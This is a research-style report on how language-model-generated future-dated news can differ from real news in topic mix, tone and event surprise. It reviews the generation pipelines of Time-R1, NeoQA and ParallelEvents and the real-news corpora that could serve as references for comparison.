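# Topic, tone and novelty skew in language-model-generated future news

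## What is synthetic future news, and what does skew mean?

Synthetic future news consists of headlines or articles written by a language model and dated after its training data ends. Researchers use it to test whether a model behaves differently when the date appears to be later, to study how models take in new facts, and to train forecasting models. An invented example, dated 14 March 2029, is the headline "County delays flood barrier vote after second contractor withdraws".

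The headline is plausible on its own, since councils do delay votes and contractors do withdraw. Whether it is typical of a day's news depends on how many of the day's other stories concern local government, how many report setbacks, and how many report something that informed people would not have expected a week earlier. A story like this might be ordinary in a real newspaper but the only one of its kind among two hundred that a model wrote for the same date.

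Skew is a systematic difference in distribution between synthetic news and a reference corpus, the real news used for comparison. How a model writes a headline helps explain where skew could come from.

### How a model produces a headline

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that are often whole words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This drawing is called sampling, and the probability of a whole headline is the product of the probabilities along the way:

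P(headline) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

The date in the prompt already shifts these probabilities. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the opening "In [year] there", with years from 1950 to 2050. On average, five verb forms (was, were, is, are, will) together received over 90% of the probability for the next word. Past forms were more likely for early years, and present and future forms for late ones. The year at which present and future forms became more likely than past forms predicted the end of a model's training data with an average error of about ten months across 13 models.

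Those 13 were base models, which have only been through pre-training, where a developer trains a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes such a model as continuing the user's text rather than answering it. If the prompt is a newspaper's masthead and a date in 2029, the model will probably continue with something like a front page, but if the prompt is a request for ten headlines, it may continue with more requests.

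Post-training turns the base model into something that follows instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good responses. In preference tuning, people (or a smaller network that predicts their preferences) choose the better of two answers from the model, and training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred answers. A third method uses a program to judge answers on tasks such as mathematics, where software can check the result. Preference judgments compare one answer with another, so they do not measure whether a thousand answers, taken together, match the distribution of events in the world.

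### Where the training data ends

The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data holds little or nothing. Developers often give it as a single day or month. Barolo notes, for example, that GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a cutoff of 30 September 2024. But Anthropic's documentation page *Models overview* lists two dates for each Claude model, a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff". These are August 2025 and January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while both are January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7.

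*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) provides an independent check. It uses 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, each with an answer that nobody could have given accurately before the news broke, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model scored the tested models' answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct ones, and a statistical procedure located the dates at which the average score dropped. Some models showed one drop and others several.

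| Model | Cutoff the developer declares | Breaks that Pęzik and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | none given | August 2022, February 2023, June 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to the first break, 0.93 between the two and 0.05 after the second. Grok-4's breaks are so close together that they are effectively one.

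Pęzik and colleagues tentatively suggest that partial cutoffs correspond to separate training stages: a main pre-training run that stops early, then lighter updates with later text. The OLMo 2 model family, which was pre-trained in two stages, provides some independent support. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year implied by its verb tenses moved from 2022 or earlier after the first stage to 2023 or later after the second. But in the benchmark's own results, models from nine developers show their first break on either 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have finished a training stage within a week of each other, so a change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the web text that everyone collects, may explain part of the pattern. Refusals also make the results harder to interpret, since post-training can teach a model to decline questions about a period that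 its training data covers.

The last break can be gradual too. On the leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 1.50 for events of December 2024, then 1.09, 0.62 and 0.21 for the following three months. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), however, reports a sharp jump in forecasting error at each model's own cutoff. It measures error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and what happened. The score rose by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 at September 2024 and by about 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 at January 2025, while human forecasters found the questions before and after the cutoffs about equally hard. The two findings are compatible, because a model can lack most knowledge of events after a certain date and still know a little about the next few months.

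A generator (the model that writes the synthetic news) may recall a few real events from the months just after its declared cutoff, and its "future" news will then look more realistic than it otherwise would. Using dates well past the last measured break reduces this risk.

### What researchers use it for

One use of synthetic future news is to test whether a model's behaviour depends on the apparent date. The researcher shows the model news dated after its training cutoff and compares its behaviour with how it behaves when shown older news. Simply stating the date is easier, but may have only a superficial effect. When van Adrichem and colleagues named a different year in the prompt, the year that models gave as the current one changed accordingly in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verb tenses did so in only 1.7%. A page of convincing news may or may not have a deeper effect.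 If the news is also odd in ways unrelated to its date, those oddities could be what changes the model's behaviour.

A second line of work studies how models learn new facts. Real events are useful as test material only for a while, because later models will have been trained on them. Altered facts, such as a United Kingdom that belongs to Oceania, conflict with other things a model has learned. Invented future events avoid both problems. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, compiled 75 hypothetical news items, including a new 100-metre record, and 375 questions that a model can answer only if it has learned the news and its consequences. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, simulated elections, tournaments, disasters and economic crises for 2030 to 2035 on a larger scale. They edited about 35% of the entities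 by hand to keep the world consistent, and had a model write training articles of roughly 1,000 words about the events.

Researchers also use synthetic news to train forecasters. *Time-R1*, a 2025 project that trains a model to reason about time, used generated news for months that its real news did not cover. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) instead builds its training questions from real dated articles in a public news archive, so the mix of events depends on what happened and on the choices of the archive's editors.

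### Topic, tone and novelty

Topic skew is a difference in topic mix, the share of items in each subject category. If 6% of the items in the reference corpus concern technology and 25% of the synthetic ones do, the synthetic news has a topic skew towards technology.

Tone skew is a difference in the sentiment or emotion that the texts express. The flood barrier story could also have the headline "County takes extra time to get flood barrier right". A collection that consistently uses positive headlines like this one has a positive tone skew, even if its topics exactly match those of real news.

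Novelty skew concerns event surprise, which is how improbable a reported event was given what was known before it happened. Real news includes surprising events, such as the fatal shooting of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive outside a New York hotel in December 2024, alongside scheduled elections and expected interest-rate decisions. A collection with no such surprises has a novelty skew. Strange wording does not count, because unusual language can describe a predictable event.

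Two samples of real news will also differ a little from each other. That difference is the noise floor, and a measured skew below it is not evidence that generated news differs from real news.

Part of any skew may come from the instructions given to the model. *NeoQA* (2025), which generates fictional events to test question answering, prompts the model for a balance of positive and negative stories. *Time-R1* (2025) tells the model to "avoid extreme or highly unlikely scenarios". In *New News*, by contrast, Park and colleagues filled one category with events that are generally somewhat surprising. Counting surprises in these collections would therefore measure the designers' choices as well as the models' tendencies.

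### A plausible item and a plausible collection

Skew is a mismatch between the mix of stories in a synthetic collection and the mix in real news. It is different from factual error and poor style. Every story in the collection is invented, so a fact-check would reject all of them without measuring the mix. An editor could read each article and find nothing wrong with it, even if the collection as a whole didn't resemble any real day's news.

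If a generator always writes the most likely story, its stories taken together will be an unlikely set of news. Similarly, if a weighted coin lands heads 70% of the time, heads is the best guess for every toss, but a hundred tosses are very unlikely to all come up heads.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran nearly this experiment on GPT-4o. In 200 separate calls, they asked the model to choose A with probability 0.7 or B with probability 0.3. It returned A every time. Correct sampling would produce that result with probability 0.7²⁰⁰, about one in 10³¹, although no single A is a wrong answer. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

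Raising the temperature, the setting that flattens the probabilities before a draw, does not fix the result. Temperature divides the gap between the options' scores, which are on a logarithmic scale. On some tasks, the most likely option scored 14 units above the next. Bringing the odds down to 70:30 would require a temperature T of about 17, since 14/T must equal ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, but the interface allows at most 2.

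Post-training seems to make this worse. Jang and colleagues compared three smaller models with their base versions, using total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for two distributions to match. The average distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. In OLMo 2 it grew at each stage of post-training. Still, all of the base models failed both of the lopsided five-option tasks. In *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of how well models produce random values, post-training usually reduced diversity but also made answers outside the permitted range less common.

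This evidence is indirect, because picking a letter or a number is a much narrower task than writing a headline. Even a model that strongly favours one kind of headline can still vary the names, places and details. The experiments show one way a collection could be skewed even though each item in it is plausible, but we can't tell from them which topics or moods a news generator would favour.

The common complaint about synthetic future news is that it has too much technology and AI, too little local news, an odd tone and few surprises. A handful of articles cannot test this, because every part of the complaint is about the collection as a whole. No published study appears to have measured all three skews on future-dated news. The complaint may also be partly wrong. Real newspapers in 2029 could carry far more about AI than those of 2023 did, in which case a generator that often writes about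 AI would be closer to the truth than its critics are. "Odd tone" is also ambiguous, since it could mean too cheerful or too grim.

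## How have researchers generated news from the future?

Three projects from 2025 and 2026 describe their procedures in enough detail to show what the designers decided and what they left to the generating model. *Time-R1* generated training examples for a model that estimates when events happen, *NeoQA* generated documents that no model could have memorised, and Zheng and colleagues generated new facts to insert into models. None of the projects aimed to reproduce a typical day's news. Their procedures are indirect evidence of skew because they show where it could enter but not how large it is.

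### Desk quotas from a real newspaper

*Time-R1* trains a model to estimate the month of an event from a headline and a short abstract. The test items are real New York Times stories from August 2024 to February 2025, so training on other real stories from those months could have leaked the answers. The researchers instead had DeepSeek-V3, a large model whose knowledge cutoff they give as July 2024, write the training stories for those months.

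For each prompt, the researchers chose a future month and a news desk (a newspaper department such as Foreign or Business). They then randomly drew three real headlines with abstracts that the desk had published between May and July 2024. DeepSeek-V3 wrote six new items for that desk and month, using the three real ones as a guide to style and content. The finished set was about half the size of the project's 7,000 real training articles from early 2024, so it had roughly 3,500 items, or 500 a month.

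The project set quotas for each desk based on the newspaper's output before 2024: Foreign 20.8%, Business 16.5%, OpEd (opinion pieces) 14.2%, National 10.9%, Washington 9.6%, Metro 8.6%, Politics 5.5% and Science 4.6%. A month of 500 items would therefore include about 104 from Foreign and 43 from Metro, the desk closest to local news. The other seven of the project's 15 desks, which include Health, Climate and Real Estate, presumably make up the remaining 9.3%.

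Before setting the quotas, the researchers removed every desk that they judged to refer less often to current events. Their list has no desk for sport, the arts or obituaries. The quotas therefore reflect the current-affairs part of one national newspaper rather than the whole paper. If the missing desks had produced 30% of all stories (an invented figure), the Foreign desk's share of the whole paper would have been 0.7 × 20.8%, or about 14.6%.

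Each desk also covers many topics. The quota ensures that about one item in six comes from the Business desk, but those items could be about steel tariffs, airline bankruptcies or AI chips, and opinion pieces can be about anything. The topic depended on DeepSeek-V3 and whichever three examples came up.

The researchers applied the same quotas to every month, although the period included a US presidential election and an inauguration. Real political coverage probably rose and fell around both. A set of articles with constant topic shares could match the newspaper's long-run average and still have the wrong mix in November 2024.

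The published procedure sets no quotas for tone or for how surprising the events are. The paper describes the DeepSeek-V3 prompt but does not print it, so the prompt may have included instructions on tone or surprise. Either way, the three examples carried the mood and storylines of one summer into the following winter. One real item, from the weeks after Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump, is headlined "After Thursday's Debate, Conservative Media Finds It Hard Not to Gloat". A prompt that included it could lead the generator to write about Biden still campaigning in the autumn, although he left the race on 21 July.

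Asking for news that suits a particular month may also make the events less surprising. The easiest way to fit a story to November is to write about something already on the calendar, such as an election, a summit or a holiday. This is a guess about the generator's behavior, since the project did not count scheduled events.

In a later stage, the small model that the project had trained wrote future news itself. For each prompt, it received one of eight themes, including foreign affairs, business, technology and politics, and wrote three items. A program then selected five varied items for each theme and month. Every theme, including technology, therefore made up an eighth of the month's 40 items.

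The prompt for this stage told the model to analyse current trends, infer how far they would have developed by the target date and write news accordingly. *Time-R1* gives an example for January 2025, headlined "Global Tech Stocks Face Pressure as AI Innovations Begin to Shape the Market". The generated abstract adds that companies that integrate AI well will gain while others may struggle. The researchers pair it with a real headline from the period, "China's A.I. Advances Spook Big Tech Investors on Wall Street", and report a similarity of 0.67 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Both items concern AI and technology shares, but the real one reports a specific shock, while the generated one could have appeared in almost any month of the previous two years. A single example cannot establish a pattern, but this one illustrates how a generated story can have the right topic without reporting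 anything surprising.

### Storylines that grow one event at a time

*NeoQA* tests whether models answer questions from the documents they receive or from memory. It uses news that GPT-4o wrote about invented people, companies and towns, so that models cannot have memorized the answers. The published examples are dated from 2024 to 2027, but they describe events in a fictional world and are not forecasts.

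The researchers first had a model list 20 news genres, from art to travel, then 20 types of event in each genre and ten one-sentence summaries for each type. From the resulting 4,000 summaries they drew 15 at random, and each became the start of a timeline of ten events. GPT-4o extended a timeline as follows:

1. It expanded the summary into an outline of ten sentences, then added up to two details to each.
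2. It corrected anything in the outline that contradicted earlier events.
3. A program looked up each new name on Wikipedia, and GPT-4o replaced any that already existed.
4. GPT-4o updated its notes on every person, place and organisation in the story.
5. It proposed a varied set of possible next events, and a program picked one at random.
6. It turned that choice into three versions of which only one could happen, and a program again picked at random. The result was the summary for the next event.

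Each genre supplied 5% of the pool, so technology and local news were as likely to be drawn as epidemics or celebrities. But 15 draws cannot cover all 20 genres, and on average about nine would be missing (20 × 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 9.3).

The genre of the first event did not determine the topic of the other nine. One timeline began under "Lifestyle" with a pop-up restaurant serving fusion desserts. A food blogger then accused the business of unethical sourcing, and by the end the story was about an audit, a public forum and a certification scheme for local vendors. A classifier might label the first event as food and the last as business or local politics.

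The researchers also used the outline prompt to steer the topics. They asked for smaller or local developments unless the genre required otherwise, and told the model to avoid words such as "groundbreaking" and "global". They also told it not to focus on AI tools, virtual reality or quantum computing unless these were highly relevant to the genre and the story so far. These instructions suggest that earlier drafts had drifted towards world-changing technology, but the researchers give no figures. The amount of technology or local news in the finished collection is therefore weak evidence of what GPT-4o would have written without these instructions.

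In step 5, the researchers told GPT-4o to propose next events that led in different directions, varied in impact and included both positive and negative developments. They did not set a ratio of positive to negative events or take one from real news. If GPT-4o proposed four positive developments and one negative one, picking at random would produce good news 80% of the time.

*NeoQA* controlled the tone of the articles separately, through four invented news outlets, one progressive, one conservative, one objective and one sensational. For every event, GPT-4o wrote three articles in each outlet's style. A quarter of the collection is therefore sensational by design, regardless of how common sensational articles are in real news.

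The random choice in step 6 was meant to move the story away from GPT-4o's most likely continuation, which might have resembled a real event from its training data. It could also make the timelines more surprising than real events. If the three versions had probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the least likely one would happen once in 20 times in reality, but a random pick selects it once in three. But GPT-4o wrote all three versions under instructions to stay realistic and continue the existing story, so they would rarely include a shock unconnected with earlier events. Without a measurement, we can't tell which effect is larger.

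The finished collection has 15 timelines, 150 events, 393 named entities and 1,800 articles with an average length of 356 tokens. (The paper's summary table gives 150 articles per timeline, but 1,800 divided by 15 is 120, which also matches 12 articles per event.) The article count overstates the sample size for an analysis of topic mix, because each event has 12 articles and each timeline links ten events into one story, so the collection has only 15 independent stories.

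The researchers dropped 1,122 questions (42.5%) because GPT-4o could not answer them correctly from the sentences that were supposed to contain the answer. They used a smaller language model to test whether each article included the facts it should and omitted the others. The results were as expected for 98.1% of the facts to include and 92.2% of those to omit. Human annotators reviewed 350 test items, and the majority agreed with the intended answer on 94% of them. These checks tested whether the questions, facts and articles fit together, but none examined the mix of stories.

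### Events built from real templates

Zheng and colleagues' dataset, ParallelEvents, describes a few large events between 2030 and 2035 in detail, as networks of linked facts. For example, Typhoon Kael has a wind speed of 130 knots, strikes Japan and causes floods in Okinawa.

Researchers began with records of real events in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. They gave a language model one record as a template, and the model produced a fictional event with the same kinds of facts. To create a chain of events, they also gave the model the record of a fictional cause, such as a volcanic eruption, and asked for an event that resulted from it, such as a tsunami. They kept facts about the future that were already public, such as the venue of a scheduled tournament.

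Two annotators, one of them an author of the paper, then looked for unrealistic events, duplicate names, impossible dates, broken tournament brackets and stereotypes. They discarded and regenerated 26.7% of the events, in addition to the hand edits to entities. The researchers filtered out 14.3% of events for being too similar to earlier ones. They also guided the election's vote counts by hand because the generated numbers were inconsistent. Construction took about 350 hours.

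GPT-4.1 then wrote six to 15 articles about each event, for a total of 345 articles and 352,521 words. The prompt specified a feature article with no quotations and no precise figures beyond those in the list of facts. Afterwards, a model compared every paragraph with the established facts and rewrote 30.9% of the paragraphs. This consistency is useful for training, but early reports of a real disaster often contradict each other, and casualty figures change for days.

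The researchers tried to balance the framing by requesting both optimistic and pessimistic articles, coverage of winning and losing teams, and reports from before and after disasters. As in *NeoQA*, they did not base the proportions on real news. The choice of events also limits the effect of balanced framing, because even an optimistic article about a city fire is about a fire.

Zheng and colleagues state that their dataset has 41 events, but their itemised list contains 36: 26 disasters, four new cities, three sports competitions, a film, a global economic crisis and a British general election. Counting the election's two alternative results and the Super Bowl halftime show as separate events would raise this to 38. The paper also reports 15,885 relations in total, but the relation "start time" alone occurs 29,324 times. Both numbers can be right only if the total leaves out attributes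 such as dates.

The choice of what to count matters more than the missing events. By number of events, disasters make up about 70% of the itemised list. By number of facts, football dominates, because the 2034 World Cup alone has 47,748, including details such as players' spouses. The questions in the largest experiment are 35.5% sport, 25.5% disasters, 17.1% new cities, 11.8% elections, 5.8% film and 4.4% economic crisis. A researcher who reused the dataset as news would have to choose one of these units before measuring topic skew.

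How surprising the events are depends largely on the templates and the sampling. Some events, like the World Cup and the basketball season, are scheduled, so only their results are uncertain. Others, like the earthquakes, come without warning. The researchers sampled characteristics such as region and severity evenly to avoid repeating the same kind of event. This makes severe earthquakes more common than they are in reality, where those of magnitude 6 are about ten times as common as those of magnitude 7. But newspapers give more space to severe disasters, so evenly sampled disasters may be closer to those in the news than to the seismic record. The annotators' check for realism makes the events less surprising, since it removes those that seem too unlikely to a person today.

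### What a corpus of major events leaves out

Most of a newspaper is about smaller things than a typhoon or a World Cup, such as court hearings, company results, council votes, and follow-ups to last week's stories. Some items, such as opinion pieces, report no event at all, and these make up one item in seven in the quotas of *Time-R1*. ParallelEvents would leave out a story about a county delaying a vote on a flood barrier unless the flood happened.

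The number of ordinary stories in a corpus also affects its rate of surprise. If a newspaper publishes 200 stories in a day and four report something that informed people would not have expected, 2% of its stories are surprising. In a corpus that keeps only those four, the rate is 100%, although the stories are just as realistic. So the common complaint that synthetic future news has too few surprises could be true of some pipelines but not others, depending on which events the designers included.

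Around 40 events over six years, or six or seven a year, are also too few to fill a front page for a chosen day in March 2032. A researcher could ask a model to write ordinary stories set in the same world, but most of the topic mix would then come from the model. Resampling the existing articles would not help either, because it cannot add articles to a category that has none.

Zheng and colleagues say they kept the scope narrow deliberately, because more automation would have made it harder to keep the events fictional, realistic and consistent. They suggest adding company mergers and new products later. They also point out that no wider world connects the items in *New News*. The comparison shows that each additional story takes more work when it must agree with more facts.

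The table lists what each procedure controlled and what it left to the generator. For *Time-R1*, it covers the training news that DeepSeek-V3 wrote.

| Pipeline | Topic | Tone | Event surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Time-R1* | Researchers set the desk shares, the same for every month. The generator chose subjects within each desk, guided by three real examples. | No published rule. The generator chose, with examples from May to July 2024. | No published rule. The generator chose; a request for a specific month may favour scheduled events. |
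| *NeoQA* | Researchers gave each genre an equal share of the starting pool, asked for local events and restricted technology. The generator chose where each story went. | Researchers required both good and bad developments among the candidates, and equal numbers of articles from four outlets. The generator chose the ratio of good to bad. | Researchers required realism and picked continuations at random. The generator wrote the candidates. |
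| Zheng and colleagues | Researchers chose six kinds of event. The generator supplied details and consequences. | Researchers asked for optimistic and pessimistic articles and for both sides' views. The generator chose the wording. | Researchers chose the templates, sampled severity evenly and removed unrealistic events. The generator invented the particulars. |

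## What does real news look like, and which corpus should stand for it?

Sport made up about 6% of the news that monitoring teams around the world recorded on 6 May 2025, according to the Global Media Monitoring Project's *GMMP 2025 Highlights of Findings* (2025). The share appears to be far larger in American local newspapers. The American Journalism Project's *We read thousands of articles by local news outlets across the country*, an undated analysis by a philanthropy that funds local newsrooms, reports that professional sport made up more than half of the content in the newspapers of record in every market it studied. A generator that gave 20% of its headlines to sport would have too much sport compared with the global figure but too little compared with the local one.

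Both figures could be accurate. The topic mix of news can be measured only after someone chooses which outlets, countries and languages to include and what counts as one item. Those choices also affect whether a generator's output looks skewed.

### Choices that change the topic mix

The articles people pick out from an outlet can differ a lot from its full output. In *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026), GPT-4o-mini sorted articles into the 17 top-level subjects of a standard news taxonomy. Politics and government ranked first among articles that American politicians had shared on Twitter, but fourth among articles from ProQuest, a newspaper database. The classifier and subjects were the same for both samples, so the difference in rank probably comes from how the articles were selected.

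Editors also choose which stories to feature. *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) tracks the top stories of ten US publishers each day, and *Does Local News Stay Local?* (2025) studies what local television stations choose to highlight on YouTube. Either corpus would be a reasonable substitute for what those organisations wanted audiences to notice, but a poor one for everything they produced.

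The national share of news also depends on whether copies are counted. Suppose 100 local papers all print the same agency report on an interest-rate decision, and each also prints one story of its own about the town council. Half of the articles are national, but only 1 in 101 distinct stories is. Readers of those papers see the mix that an article count gives, while a count of distinct stories describes what reporters covered. The difference matters in practice because the American Journalism Project found that wire copy, syndicated pieces and other shared nonlocal material made up as much as half of some outlets' output.

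The right reference corpus depends on what the synthetic news is supposed to imitate, so researchers need to decide that before they can judge whether its mix is wrong. If an evaluation shows a model the front page of one newspaper, the reference should be front pages of similar newspapers, including the stories they took from news agencies. If it shows a list of headlines from around the world, a broad collection without duplicates is a better match.

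### Topics and local news in measured samples

*Who Makes the News?* (2025), from the Global Media Monitoring Project, sampled 30,049 articles from newspapers, radio, television and news websites in 94 countries. Politics and government accounted for 26%, social and legal news for 19%, the economy for 17%, and crime and violence for 16%. Science and health made up 8%, and celebrity, arts and media 6%. Gender-based violence, a separate category, made up 1.8%.

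This wide sample covers a single day, when the major story was the election of a new pope. That story may have raised the share of whichever category the coders put it in. According to the Global Media Monitoring Project's *GMMP 2025 Key Findings* (2025), sport shared a category with celebrity, arts and media until 2025, so its 6% share has no direct counterpart in earlier rounds. Technology has no category of its own, so the breakdown can't be used to test whether generated news contains too much of it.

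Crime looks much less prominent in an American sample from the same spring. *Shaping The Narrative* (Weinzierl, Macuixtle and Mastrine, 2025), a report for the media-ratings company AllSides, groups US outlets' coverage from April and May 2025 by topic. The topics with more than 5% of coverage were the economy, the Trump administration, politics, international news, immigration, and arts and entertainment. Crime, education, health and science each had less than 5%.

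The gap between 16% and less than 5% may reflect a real difference between American national outlets and the world's news. But it could also come from differences in the categories, since a story about a migrant's arrest might count as crime in one scheme and immigration in the other. Schemes can also go out of date quickly. A category for the Trump administration worked for the spring of 2025 but will be of little use for news dated 2032.

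The best-known baseline for local news is a Duke University analysis of 16,000 stories from 100 US communities. Nieman Lab's *An analysis of 16,000 stories, across 100 U.S. communities* (2018) reported that the researchers found very little actual local news. *Research on Local News*, a summary by the campaign group Rebuild Local News, puts the share at 17% of local newspaper content. Its wording implies that a story had to be about the local community and also address a "critical information need". A report on a school football match might meet only the first condition, so the share of stories that are simply local could be higher than 17%.

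The baseline has probably also changed over time. Rebuild Local News cites a study of 121 newspapers by the political scientists Danny Hayes and Jennifer Lawless, in which coverage of local politics fell by 56% between 1999 and 2017. The American Journalism Project has more recent findings that also suggest a low local share, but it publishes no sampling table and has an interest in showing that local reporting needs money. Even so, anyone who assumes that local newspapers print mostly local news will probably set the reference level for local coverage too high.

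"Local" needs a careful definition in a mixed collection, because a council vote in Leeds is local news to readers in Leeds and regional or foreign news to everyone else. For synthetic news, a workable rule is to call a story local if the event mainly concerns one town, city or county, wherever the outlet is. Counting only stories about the outlet's own community would give a different figure, so the same rule has to apply to the real and the generated items.

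### What the large corpora contain

Researchers who need millions of articles often use Common Crawl News (CC-News) or GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone. CC-News is a free archive that has collected pages from news sites since 2016. GDELT monitors broadcast, print and web news in more than 100 languages, and its event records go back to 1979. It supplies links and automatically coded information about each article, but not the text.

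El Ouadi and Beskow (2026), in *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT*, compared the two datasets for the first half of 2023. They were similar in size, with about 104 million articles in CC-News and 96 million in GDELT. But CC-News drew on 27,032 web domains and GDELT on 63,325, and only 4,626 appeared in both, or 5.4% of the distinct domains. English accounted for 44% of articles in CC-News and 36% in GDELT, so an English-only reference would leave out more than half of each.

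Collections with different sources can still carry similar news. Kwak and An (2016), in *Two Tales of the World*, compared GDELT with Event Registry, another global collection, and found that the two differed greatly in scale and sources but showed very similar patterns in the countries they covered. El Ouadi and Beskow leave topic classification to future work, so their comparison of CC-News and GDELT doesn't show how far the topic mixes differ.

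It does show that CC-News needs cleaning. The shoe company Nike contributed more than 92,000 pages, many of them product announcements, and Reddit close to 20,000. The most frequent domain was the company section of the French newspaper *Le Figaro*'s website, and its property section came sixth. The two supplied about 1.9 million pages, or 1.8% of the total. If most of those pages are listings, as the section names suggest, a topic count of the uncleaned corpus would overstate the share of business and property.

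Giving every outlet equal weight would create another problem, because nearly half of the result would come from sites that hardly published anything in six months. El Ouadi and Beskow write that domains with ten or fewer articles account for 46% of GDELT. This must be a share of domains rather than articles, because even if all 63,325 domains had ten articles each, they would supply less than 1% of all articles.

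A common remedy is to keep only a few well-known outlets. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) filtered CC-News and additional pages they collected themselves for articles from CBS News, CNBC, CNN, Forbes and NPR. Their corpus has 1,246,973 English articles from January 2019 to December 2024. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* drew about 248,000 deduplicated articles from Forbes, CNN, Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times. Both collections are clean, but two of the five outlets in the first specialise in business, and neither collection includes an American local newspaper. Reuters and the Associated Press are missing from recent CC-News data because they block its crawler, although newspapers may reprint their reports.

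Two more archives are narrower but better organised. Media Cloud, an academic project, groups online outlets into collections, for example by country, and lets researchers count the stories that match a search. The New York Times provides headlines, abstracts and desk labels for its own archive, which let *Time-R1* set quotas by desk.

| Corpus | Coverage | Main problem as a reference | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
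| CC-News | News sites worldwide, since 2016 | Contains shops, listings and forums; lacks publishers that block the crawler | Free, with page text |
| GDELT | Broadcast, print and web news in over 100 languages; event records since 1979 | Very many tiny sources; labels come from automatic coding | Free links and metadata, no article text |
| Media Cloud | Online news in selected collections of outlets | The mix depends on who is in each collection | Free search, counts and links, no article text |
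| New York Times archive | One newspaper, since 1851 | One national newsroom's priorities | Free headlines, abstracts and labels; full articles need a subscription |

Ordinary web search is a weaker option for reconstructing a past month. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* avoids it because publishers update articles after publication and search rankings can reflect later events. A search for news from a past March could favour the stories that turned out to matter, which would make the month look more eventful than it seemed at the time. CC-News largely avoids this problem because its monthly snapshots are fixed.

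Recent corpora also contain some text written by language models. JournalismPakistan's *AI reshapes newsroom work while sparking disclosure debate* (2026) describes a study of nearly 200,000 US newspaper articles, of which about 9% included AI-generated or AI-assisted content. The share was highest for weather and health, and small local outlets used such text far more than major papers did. Most of these articles presumably report real events, so AI use should distort the topic mix less than the tone. If models write in a distinctive tone, a reference corpus from 2025 or 2026 will already contain a little of it, and the measured tone skew will be slightly too small.

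### The sentiment of headlines

The longest of these baselines for tone comes from *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* (Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt, 2022), which used language models to label more than 23 million headlines published by 47 popular US outlets between 2000 and 2019. One model classified each headline as positive or negative. On 1,120 headlines that people had also labelled, it matched the human label 75% of the time, while people agreed with each other 80% of the time.

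Headlines became more negative over the period, and the decline steepened after 2010. The average sentiment score fell by 314%. A fall of more than 100% from a positive score means the average went from positive to negative. For example, a score of +0.10 would have become about −0.21. The percentage is large partly because the starting score was close to zero, and it doesn't mean that three times as many headlines were negative.

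Some of the 47 outlets did not exist in 2000, so the changing set of outlets could have produced the trend. Rozado and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 18 outlets with headlines for every year and found the same pattern. Right-leaning outlets were more negative on average than left-leaning ones throughout. The researchers point out that the difference could come from different language about the same events or from different topics. A comparison of tone between real and generated news has the same ambiguity unless it also accounts for topic.

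A second model assigned emotions. Between 2000 and 2019, the share of headlines expressing fear rose by 150%, anger by 104%, sadness by 54% and disgust by 29%, while the share of neutral headlines fell by 30%. These labels are much less reliable than the positive and negative ones. The model matched human labels on only 39% of headlines, and people agreed with each other on 36%. For the emotion of surprise it did no better than chance, so the researchers dropped that category. (It would not have measured event surprise anyway.)

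Errors on single headlines partly cancel out in a large sample. Rozado and colleagues tested how large the sample has to be by simulating known trends and adding errors at the model's rates. With 100 headlines a year, the averages did not recover the trends. With 2,000, they matched the trends loosely for most emotions, and with 10,000, they matched moderately to very well for all emotions except surprise. An emotion profile of 200 synthetic headlines from this classifier would therefore be close to worthless, even with a good reference corpus.

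The series covers popular US outlets and stops in 2019, so it has no figures for local papers in 2026, for example. But the sentiment model is public, so a researcher can run it on both recent and generated headlines. This is safer than comparing a new classifier's output with Rozado and colleagues' published averages.

### AI's changing share of the news

A reference corpus also goes out of date when coverage of a subject grows. If AI's share of the articles in a group of newspapers rose from 3% in 2023 to 8% in 2026 (invented figures), a generator that matched the 2026 share would appear to write almost three times as many articles about AI as it should when compared with the 2023 corpus.

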